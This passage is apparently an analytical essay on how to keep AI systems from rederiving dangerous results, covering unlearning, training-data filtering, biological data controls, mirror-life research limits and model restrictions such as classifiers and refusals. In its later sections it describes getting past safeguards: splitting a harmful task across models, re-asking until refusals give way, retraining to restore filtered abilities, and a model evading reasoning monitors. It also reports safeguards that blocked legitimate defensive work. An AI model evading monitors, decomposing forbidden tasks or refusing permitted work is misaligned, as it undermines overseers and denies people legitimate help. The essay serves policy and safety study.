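Experiments are harder to hide than derivations, which someone can do secretly on a private computer. Better reasoning cannot always speed up experiments, because cells take time to divide and metals take time to cool. Experiments also require equipment and supplies, whose sellers usually keep customer records. Some have effects that people can detect from far away. For example, seismic stations around the world recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

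An outsider in a hurry could run many experiments at once, but would need more equipment and larger orders, which are easier to notice. Renting an automated laboratory avoids buying the equipment but gives the laboratory's owner a record of the work. The AI's reasoning leaves a similar record only if the outsider rents the model from a company.

The time that legitimate research takes is a poor guide to how long defenders would have. *AI, agentic models and lab automation for scientific discovery* describes a lung fibrosis drug, designed with AI, that entered phase 2 human trials in 2024. A company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, while a reckless actor might accept far weaker evidence and skip most of the tests.

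Traces also help only if someone understands them and acts in time. In 1994, people living near a compound of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo complained of strange smells, and police later found chemical residue in the soil. The police had not yet raided the compound when the cult released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Most suspicious signs are less clear, because the early steps towards a dangerous result can look like ordinary research. Officials who do not know the suppressed result may not know what to look for, and telling suppliers what to report would give the suppliers a hint about the result.

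A project that needs more experiments is also more likely to be noticed. Suppose each experiment has an independent 1% chance of attracting attention. A project with 500 experiments would then have a more than 99% chance of being detected. In the earlier example, a project using a model as accurate as those tested on BrainBench needed 187 experiments on average, which would give it about an 85% chance. A project with only ten would have about a 10% chance. AI that predicts results more accurately would therefore make a project harder to detect as well as cheaper, even if the last step still required a laboratory.

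## Withholding the public science a result depends on

Watching laboratories helps only when a result needs a laboratory. For derivation-bound knowledge, a government could instead try to withhold the premises outsiders would need to derive the result. That would mean keeping ordinary science, most of it harmless by itself, from the public.

Physicists tried withholding basic science during the Second World War. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement of how suitable graphite was for a nuclear reactor. German physicists made their own measurement with impure graphite, wrongly concluded that graphite would not work, and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much the unpublished measurement mattered, because at least one German physicist suspected that impurities had skewed the result. The secrecy also drew attention to the research.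 In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, inferred that a secret bomb project existed, and wrote to Stalin.

### The inference problem

People who secure databases have worked on a smaller version of this problem for decades. They call it the inference problem, and Farkas and Jajodia surveyed the research in *The Inference Problem* (2002). Suppose a company hides each employee's salary. If one open table lists everyone's rank and another lists the salary for each rank, anyone who reads both can work out the hidden salaries. Totals can reveal them too. If the company publishes the combined pay of a ten-person team, and then of the nine who remain after someone leaves, the difference is the salary of the person who left.

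A database's owner has to choose which entries to hide so that nobody can infer a secret from the rest. Clifton (2000) noted that data mining makes this harder, because software can find that a secret is probably true even when it does not follow logically from the released entries. Clifton's remedy was to calculate how small a released sample must be for such tools to give unreliable answers. A small sample can hide a statistical pattern, but it does little to hide a result that follows from two or three facts.

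Public science is harder to withhold than the entries in a database, whose owner has a complete list of them and can decide who sees each one. Nobody has such a list for science, and readers also draw on what they already know.

### A toy case

Suppose a hazardous result follows from any of three sets of premises: {A, B}, {A, C} or {B, D, E}. The premises' values to harmless research are 50 for A, 8 for B, 3 for C, 2 for D and 9 for E. The holders of the secret want to block all three routes to the result while losing as little of this value as possible.

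| Premises withheld | Value lost | Routes still open |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | {B, D, E} |
| B | 8 | {A, C} |
| A and D | 52 | none |
| B and C | 11 | none |

Of the choices that block every route, withholding B and C gives up the least value, 11. In general, the holders want a set of withheld premises *W* that contains at least one premise from every route and minimises the sum of *v*(*x*) over *W*, where *v*(*x*) is the value of premise *x*.

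Withholding A would block two of the three routes, but A is also by far the most valuable premise. This is probably common, because a premise that appears in many derivations tends to be a general theory or method that harmless research also uses. Withholding several narrow premises instead usually hinders that research less.

Withholding narrow premises means keeping more secrets. If either B or C gets out, a route opens. The same is true of any set with no unnecessary premises, since a premise whose release opened no route would not need to be withheld. If B and C each have a 5% chance of getting out in a year, independently, containment has nearly a 10% chance of failing that year and about a 64% chance of failing within ten years. To survive any single leak, the holders would have to remove two premises from every route. Withholding everything except E does this at the lowest cost, 63.

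The loss from withholding also depends on what is already public. If B had already been published, the holders would have to withhold A and D, for a total loss of 52. If A and B had both been published, no choice of premises to withhold would work. Withholding is therefore mainly useful for premises that nobody has published yet, or for keeping published ones out of AI systems.

Computer scientists call this the hitting set problem, and it is NP-hard. Five premises allow only 32 choices, few enough to check by hand, but 100 allow more than 10^30. Still, a fast method can often come close to the best answer, as it can when finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

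Overlooking a route is much worse. Suppose someone discovers that D and E are enough by themselves. The holders who withheld B and C have left both public, so their choice fails. They have to withhold D as well, which raises the total burden to 13. The increase is tiny, but they will withhold D in time only if they find the new route before an outsider does.

To be certain, the holders would have to show that the remaining premises together do not imply the result. They could ask the best available AI system to derive the result from those premises. Success would reveal a route they had missed, but failure would not prove that none exists.

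### Making a model forget enough

The same problem arises when a developer wants to remove a fact from a trained model. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the fact that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the developer removes this fact but the model still contains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father, anyone can deduce the removed fact from those two.

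Wu and colleagues defined success with an idea from logic. The deductive closure of a set of facts is everything that follows from them under a given list of rules. If *K* is what the model knew, *U* is what it has forgotten and *R* is the list of rules, a model has deeply unlearned a fact *k* when

*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

where Ω stands for the closure and *K* \ *U* for the facts that remain. Superficial unlearning removes *k* itself but leaves it in the closure.

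They tested this with 100 invented people, 400 family relationships, 300 facts about birthplaces, birth years and jobs, and 48 rules such as the one that links Camila to Wyatt. Deleting one relationship properly could require deleting more than ten facts. For over half of the relationships, a search found between 6 and 17 different sets of facts that could be deleted to do this, none containing an unnecessary fact.

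The researchers then trained four language models on the invented families and used four common unlearning methods to delete 55 relationships, one at a time. They measured how much of a sufficient set each method removed and how many of the other facts the model kept. No method averaged 80% on both measures. At best, removing at least 80% of a sufficient set for one relationship also removed 23% of the other facts. The methods did better on the larger models, but the largest had only 8 billion parameters.

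Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tried to reduce the damage by choosing what to delete, much as in the toy case. For each of 100 facts about characters in the Harry Potter novels, they searched a model for chains of other facts that supported it, then calculated which facts to delete to break every chain with the least damage. This is easier than the general problem because each route is a chain linking one character to another, and computers can quickly find the least damaging way to cut such chains.

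The table gives the results for one unlearning method on Google's Gemma4-31B-Base. The first score, from 0 to about 1, measures how much the supporting chains weakened. The second is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answered the same way as before.

| What the researchers deleted | Chains weakened | Nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| The target facts only | 0.39 | 93% |
| The target facts and all the support they found | 1.00 | 20% |
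| The target facts and the cheapest cut | 0.58 | 84% |

With two of the other methods, deleting all the support reduced the model's score on a reasoning test to zero. Deleting it selectively avoided this but left many chains partly intact.

The search inside Gemma found 1,376 valid chains, about half as many as the 2,794 in a reference map built from the novels. Holders of a real secret would have no such map, so they could not tell how many routes they had missed. Forgetting also became less effective as the number of target facts grew. On a second model, the average score fell from 0.99 for 50 facts to 0.73 for 200.

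Wang and colleagues counted a chain of supporting facts as weak when the model had lost confidence in at least one of them. They did not test whether the altered model could still work out the target, so the scores show only that the support was weaker. They also used the model's confidence in a fact to measure how much would be lost by deleting it. Confidence is a poor measure of a fact's value, because a model can be equally confident in a trivial fact and in one that thousands of researchers need.

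### Routes nobody has noticed

Real scientific literature contains routes to results that nobody has listed, not even the researchers whose papers form those routes. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge". *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles arguing that fish oil in the diet causes certain changes in the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten. Together, the articles suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Nobody had proposed this before Swanson, and the citations did not show that the two groups of articles were related.

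A clinical trial soon tested the idea. Swanson later reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had given fish oil to patients in a 32-person trial and concluded that it "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". The trial was small, and one success does not show how often such combinations are right. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) described the general pattern as two sets of articles that are informative together but do not cite each other and are not cited together by any third paper.

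An official screening those 59 articles for hazards would have had no reason to connect them. Each was harmless, and the people best qualified to judge one group had probably never read the other. A field with 10,000 narrow topics contains about 50 million pairs of topics, too many for people to examine. Swanson found the connection by hand. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, recovered it semi-automatically from statements that software had extracted from the literature, though their task was easier because they knew what they were looking for. A language model that has read both groups of articles can look for such links without anyone preparing the statements first.

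The holders are unlikely to block an unknown route by accident. If they withhold 1% of all premises, and the route uses five premises at random, the chance that they have blocked it is about 5%. The real chance may be higher, because routes to the same result often share premises, but there may be many unknown routes to block.

### Leaving text out of a model's training data

AI developers can leave selected documents out of a model's training text without removing anything from libraries. This is different from teaching a finished model to refuse questions. The most thorough public test of this approach is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

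They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version removed all the flagged documents, between 8% and 9% of the total. A milder version used a small AI model to recover some harmless flagged documents for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

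The researchers then tested the models with harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. In one of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also withstood more than ten times as much further training on the missing subject as models with the best earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is still not much training for a determined adversary. They think assembling good training material may be harder. The dataset and tests they used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, although nobody knows how good an adversary's material would need to be.

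The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects or in high-school and college biology. But they excluded virology and medical genetics from that comparison because those subjects overlap too much with the material they had removed. It is therefore unknown how much the removal would hinder vaccine researchers, who need the overlapping material most.

More precise filtering can reduce the loss of useful knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out individual words and parts of words instead of whole documents. They tried to remove knowledge of medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology. For the same loss in medicine, models trained this way retained more biology than models trained with document filtering. In the toy case, this would be like splitting a premise and withholding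 only the part the dangerous result depends on.

The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. But these models are very small, and medicine is a much broader target than a single secret.

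O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, as the tiger and zebra example would suggest. Someone who can supply that passage already has the result, but an outsider could supply the published premises and ask the model to combine them.

Neither experiment tested whether a model could derive the removed knowledge from what remained. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, framed as whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. Filters look for documents that discuss the hazard. In the toy case, such a filter would remove papers that state the hazardous result but leave A to E, so it would work only if the model could not derive the result from them.

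### Leaving viruses out of biological models

Developers of biological models have used the same safeguard. These models learn from gene or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. For Evo 2, a DNA model, the developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells out of the training data. For ESM3-open, a protein model, the developers left out a large set of viral proteins. They found that this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and hardly affected its other predictions.

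Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues measured the effect more carefully in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in their training data. The largest filtered model was noticeably worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations than its unfiltered equivalent. At the three smallest sizes, the difference was too small to be sure of. Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed at any size, so filtering had little effect on most harmless work, and nearly all the loss was in research on viruses.

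The protection was uneven and easy to reverse. Most of the largest model's drop in performance came from one family of viruses, and performance on some other families barely fell. Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance at modest cost, though the cost rose with model size. Other researchers had already improved some of Evo 2's abilities in this area by training it on excluded material. In both cases the missing data remained public, so anyone who downloaded the models could also get it.

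The same experiment gives a rare measurement of how much a model can infer about withheld data. Maiwald and colleagues scored each model by how closely its ranking of the effects of mutations matched the ranking found in laboratory experiments. From the smallest model size to the largest, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The score of a filtered model, trained without any protein labelled as viral, rose by 0.071, about 36% as much (95% interval 13% to 60%). The filtered model had presumably learned general rules about proteins that also apply to viruses, though some non-viral relatives of viral proteins were still in its training data and may have helped. Larger filtered models therefore got better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size.

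### Tiered access to biological data

If outsiders can restore a model's missing knowledge from public databases, the next step is to restrict the databases. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., *Science*, 2026) proposes doing this. It sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much each type of data would contribute to dangerous abilities in an AI model. Each level has its own restrictions. The proposed rules focus on data that laboratories have yet to produce, because older data has already been widely copied.

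This approach works best for data-bound knowledge. An AI system cannot easily replace thousands of missing measurements by reasoning, as the poor predictions for RNA showed. But the levels rank each type of data separately by its expected contribution, and a system might be able to infer a dangerous result by combining two datasets that each deserve a low level.

Jaime Yassif, of the security organisation NTI, considers it unsettled whether the controls would cover only data about human pathogens or much more of biology. Maiwald and colleagues' result suggests that narrow controls would leave useful information in the remaining data, while broad ones would affect far more harmless research.

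Restricting access to data would do the most harm in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal, considers how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Vaccine developers started from the genome of the virus, which scientists posted online in January 2020. Delaying that release while officials checked who wanted the genome would have delayed the vaccines too. An exemption for emergencies would avoid the delay, but it would make the data public when interest in it was highest.

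So far there is little to measure. In May, Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, described US federal biological data as "fragmented, siloed, and ungoverned". Judd recommended a pilot programme and a single tiered system to replace each agency's separate agreements. The plan would make it easier to combine data from different agencies. That would help researchers but also give anyone with access more premises to combine, so a tiered system would have to control joint access to datasets as well as access to each one.

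### Stopping research before mirror life

The strictest way to withhold a premise is never to discover it. Scientists are debating whether to take this approach with mirror life. Most molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout. At the end of 2024, an international group of scientists warned that making one could threaten humanity's existence, partly because such bacteria might cause infections that the body could not fight (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

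Some of the signatories had wanted to build mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included recipients of a $3 million US grant awarded in 2019 to design and build them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Reconsidering "Mirror Life"* quotes the group's recommendation "that research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted".

That recommendation covers the final result but leaves open which earlier steps to stop. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) argued that people could read it as allowing all precursor research until making the bacterium was almost trivial, or as forbidding anything that could someday contribute. The second reading would lead to the absurd conclusion that biochemistry itself should stop, because, they wrote, "All biochemistry produces precursor knowledge."

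The earliest precursors to a mirror organism are also the most useful. Mirror molecules could lead to new drugs, and speakers at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) saw significant benefits and few risks in the molecules themselves. The molecules resemble premise A in the toy case, which is valuable and needed for the hazard but harmless alone. Ting Zhu (2025), who works on mirror molecules, was wary of sudden calls for "hard limits on basic research and funding" and noted that researchers still disagreed about how soon anyone could make a mirror organism.

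Forbidding a later step might sacrifice less research. According to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (February 2026), some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A ban on making a mirror ribosome would leave research on simpler mirror molecules alone, but it would prevent mirror bacteria only if every route to them required that step. It would also end any harmless research that needed a mirror ribosome.

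Slides from a National Academies workshop suggested a series of barriers instead, each "a place to pause" while scientists and the public weigh the benefits and risks of going further. This helps when the list of routes is incomplete, because researchers can look for ways round the next barrier before anyone reaches it. But after each pause more of the premises are published, and nobody can withdraw them if the next barrier turns out to be the wrong one.

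By early 2026 scientists had not agreed on where research toward mirror bacteria should stop. A pause could still be more effective here than in mathematics or cryptography, because making a mirror bacterium would take years of difficult laboratory work that AI could not replace by reasoning alone. A pause would require laboratories in every capable country to forgo the same experiments, but it would not require hiding the idea, which has been public since Louis Pasteur suggested a mirror-image living world in 1860.

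## Restricting AI models, and the least restricted one

Once every premise of a dangerous result is public, its holders have nothing left to withhold from outsiders, but they can still try to restrict the AI systems that could derive the result. If every capable system refused to derive it, or did so only for people the holders trust, outsiders would have to work it out themselves, and rederivation would stay about as rare as it was before AI.

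### Four kinds of restriction

Developers can restrict what a model knows, what it may reason about, what it may say and who may use it. Filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, restricts what a model knows, but the model can still reason from premises a user supplies.

A restriction on reasoning would stop a model partway through a derivation, before it had an answer to reveal. No major developer appears to have announced such a restriction for forbidden subjects. The nearest example is OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes classifiers, AI systems that sort text into categories. They check the model's written reasoning and actions, and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. OpenAI built them to catch a model exceeding its instructions, but a developer could use the same method to detect particular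 subjects.

This kind of monitoring depends on the model writing down what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the problem may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A hard derivation needs a lot of reasoning, so it may be easier to monitor.

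Developers can restrict what a model says by training it to refuse some requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Classifiers can then catch some of the requests the model fails to refuse.

The clearest restriction on who may use a model covers Astra's advanced cyber functions. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to offer these functions first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

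Refusals and access rules don't remove a model's ability to rederive dangerous results. Anyone who steals the model's parameters or borrows a trusted user's account may get around them. A model that never learned the relevant science would be less dangerous if stolen, but also less useful to trusted users.

### Building the nuclear classifier

The best-documented attempt to filter a secret subject is a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude models. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, which it announced in August 2025.

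The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither could give the other its real data. They instead tested the classifier on invented prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

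These three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. A test of 300 prompts would then have included only about 80 harmless ones, and even a classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless prompts would make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in 20. Almost all real conversations are harmless, so even a very low false-alarm rate matters. If one conversation in 100,000 were worrying and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every real case.

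Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged conversations by Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, though the testers' prompts were deliberately worrying. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out that it can be hard to tell a legitimate researcher from someone trying to build a bomb.

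### Filtering for a result nobody may describe

The NNSA wrote its list in a form it could share with Anthropic, so the company could build the filter without learning the secrets behind it. This was possible because it is public knowledge that nuclear weapons exist and roughly which subjects are relevant, so the filter can cover the whole subject area around the secrets.

Filtering for a result is harder when its subject is also secret. The holders would have to tell each developer which subject to filter, and that would hint that the result exists. If the holders are a foreign government or a private company, the people writing the filter may not know that the result exists.

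A narrow filter can also give users hints. If it blocks a conversation only when they get close to the secret, they could learn from each refusal. Twenty questions would reduce a million candidates to one if each question halved the number remaining. A broader filter would reveal less but block more harmless research.

The holders could give developers a hash of the secret, a code computed from its text. Software could use the hash to check a model's answers without revealing the secret. But ordinary hashes match only exact copies, and the same finding can be worded in many ways.

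A second AI system could instead judge whether each new result is dangerous, without using a list. It would need to understand the result about as well as the system that derived it. Each time it blocked a dangerous result, the developer's records might contain a new copy, which the developer would have to protect.

### Harmless steps

A filter that blocks a finished result offers little protection if users can get the parts separately. If the full derivation takes ten steps, a user can ask for each step in a different conversation and combine the answers by hand. Each step may be ordinary science with many harmless uses, so there is no good reason to block it.

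In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that did not. The weaker model broke a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, sent those to the capable model, and used the answers to finish the task. The pair succeeded much more often than either model alone on tasks such as writing malicious code.

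OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra are better at considering several conversations together, and that it examines more context for high-risk users. This makes it harder to hide a derivation by splitting it across conversations in one account. Someone who spreads the steps across several companies could still avoid detection unless the companies compared their users' conversations, which would be a serious loss of privacy.

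Splitting a derivation into separate questions works best for people who already know its outline, because the user has to decide which ten questions to ask, and that may be the hardest part. Zhao and colleagues' small models were likewise much better at following steps than at finding them. Restrictions may therefore still stop someone who doesn't know where to start but do much less against an expert who is missing a few pieces of the derivation.

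### The weakest link

Even a perfect filter protects only the model it is attached to. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) gave economists a way to analyse this kind of shared protection. The paper is about public goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. Economists had usually assumed that the total benefit was the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer pointed out that it can instead depend on the smallest contribution.

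His example was an island where each landowner builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so if landowner *i* builds a wall of height *x*ᵢ, the island's protection is

*X* = min *x*ᵢ

This is the weakest-link rule. Under the opposite, best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. Vaccine research roughly fits this rule, because one success can protect everyone.

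Suppose five developers have models that could derive a suppressed result, and their restrictions score 9, 9, 8, 8 and 2 out of 10. The group's protection is 2, because someone seeking the result can use the least restricted model. Raising a 9 to a 10 would not change that, but raising the 2 to an 8 would raise the group's protection to 8. By this reasoning, Anthropic's offer to share its approach with other developers could do more for containment than further improvements to its own classifier. A model too weak to derive the result does not lower the group's protection, however few restrictions it has.

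Hirshleifer's conclusion was fairly optimistic. He showed that people are less tempted to neglect a weakest-link good than an ordinary public good, because anyone who builds a low wall also reduces their own protection. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly supported this.

The optimism may not carry over to AI. A developer might doubt that the hazard is real, or earn enough from an unrestricted model to accept the risk. A government might want the result for itself. Once one capable model is unrestricted, other developers also have less reason to restrict theirs, because the restrictions drive away customers and no longer keep the result from anyone who can use the unrestricted model.

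### When one of many developers fails

Even developers who all intend to restrict their models will sometimes fail. If *n* developers each have a chance *q* of failing in a year, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With ten developers and a 1% annual chance each, this is 9.6% a year and about 87% over 20 years. The table holds *q* at 1% and varies the number of developers.

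| Developers | At least one failure in 1 year | In 20 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 18% | 63% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 87% | over 99.99% |
| 30 | 26% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

Each of the ten developers would need a yearly failure chance of about 0.05%, or one failure in roughly 1,900 years, to keep their combined 20-year risk below 10%. The 1% figure is an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate.

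Real failures are not independent. If all ten developers bought the same filter from one supplier, a single flaw could expose every model at once. The yearly chance of at least one failure would then be only 1%, but the failure would be much larger. If failures never happened together, for example because attackers tried one developer after another and stopped when they succeeded, the yearly chance would be 10%. As long as each developer has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one failure must lie between these two figures, so assuming independence already gives a figure close to the worst case.

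Shared parts do more damage by raising each developer's 1% chance of failure. A flaw that lets an attacker bypass the restrictions on ten models is far more useful than one that works on a single model, so people will look harder for it. Common rules can lower each developer's chance of failure by forcing careless companies to improve. But if the rules don't cover one way to derive the result, every developer who follows them will have the same gap.

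### How far behind open-weight models are

The formula covers developers who try to keep their models restricted. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so users can remove the safeguards. For these models, the question is when they become capable enough to do the derivation.

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general ability, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

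In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly longer lag in cybersecurity, of four to seven months, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The lag had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI warned against applying these results to other fields.

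Open-weight models were also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The lag therefore delays both P2 and P3, and when it ends, outsiders may get a system that is both cheaper and unrestricted.

The lag can be much longer on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, then the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, scored 32.2% on exploit development, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards off. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In First Proof's October test of research mathematics, referees judged Kimi K3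 less capable than the best model of December 2025, which suggests a lag of at least nine months in that field.

More recent estimates disagree about whether the gap is growing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had replaced it. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, could fall nine months behind as their developers lose access to advanced chips and to the outputs of American models.

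All of these estimates compare publicly available models. A company's unreleased models may be further ahead, so its staff could derive a result well before outsiders can. But if derivation follows the same pattern as other abilities, restrictions on closed models alone would usually delay outsiders by less than a year.

### Biological tools

In biology, the least restricted system may be one of the specialised tools researchers use to predict protein structures or design genetic sequences, rather than a language model. Many of these tools are small enough to run on a laboratory's own computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, reported that only 3% of 375 surveyed biological AI tools had any safeguards. It also reported that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open.

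The 3% figure overstates the danger, because many of the 375 tools probably don't need safeguards. The figures for the best-performing tools are more worrying. Existing safeguards also may not last. Researchers restored some of the abilities that Evo 2's developers had tried to leave out. These tools do only narrow tasks and usually need an expert to run them, but a general AI agent could increasingly take over the expert's role. A restricted language model could also hand part of a derivation to an unrestricted tool without either system doing anything that looks dangerous.

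### The case for restricting models anyway

Few organisations can afford to train the most capable models, so governments have a small number of developers to watch. These developers depend on scarce chips, which also gives governments some influence over them. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had allegedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

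Restrictions on a closed model may also keep an ability out of open-weight models trained on its outputs, at least for a while. An American official accused Moonshot AI of training its open-weight model Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on cyber ones, since Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for cyberattacks and so leave few examples to copy. The accusation remains unproven, and Kimi K3 could have done poorly for other reasons.

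Delays from different sources add up. Suppose the best closed model can first derive a result in 2028, an open-weight model can do so six months later, and an attacker then needs two years of laboratory work. Defenders would have until 2030 to prepare, and each further restriction would give them more time.

A recent case in cryptography shows how defenders might use the delay. OpenAI and Anthropic said in December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the National Security Agency then urged the agencies responsible for national security systems to move to newer encryption. The article also warns that thieves could target any code-breaking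 methods the companies hold. If both companies found the same weaknesses, others with similar models probably could too, so the delay is useful mainly because it gives defenders time to replace the encryption.

Restricted models could also give early warning. The holders of a secret could keep testing, under tight security, whether the best closed model can derive it. They might then find out that it can several months before an open-weight model can do the same. Other restricted models could be used to test newly published ones for dangerous abilities, or to help detect users splitting a derivation across many accounts. None of this could recall a model whose parameters were already public, but it could reveal a developer who was about to break the rules.

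### Keeping the restrictions for ever

Permanent containment would require these restrictions to last as long as the result stayed dangerous. If ten developers each had the same independent chance of failure, that chance would have to be about 0.01% per year to keep the chance of any failure in a century below 10%.

The number of developers would probably grow as well. If the cost of training a model with a given ability fell fourfold each year, a model that cost $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in five years and $1,000 in ten. That rate is an assumption, but with any steady fall, universities, small companies and individuals could eventually afford to train such a model. Restrictions that began with a few large developers would then have to cover all of these new ones too, unless governments also controlled the computing hardware.

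Much of the burden would fall on harmless users. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. It defended itself with an open-weight GLM model instead, which it could not have done if every capable model had carried the same restrictions.

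Restrictions burden developers too. OpenAI said that stricter security for its research had caused "great cost and delays". Companies may accept this after a serious incident, but they would have to keep accepting it through decades in which nothing went wrong.

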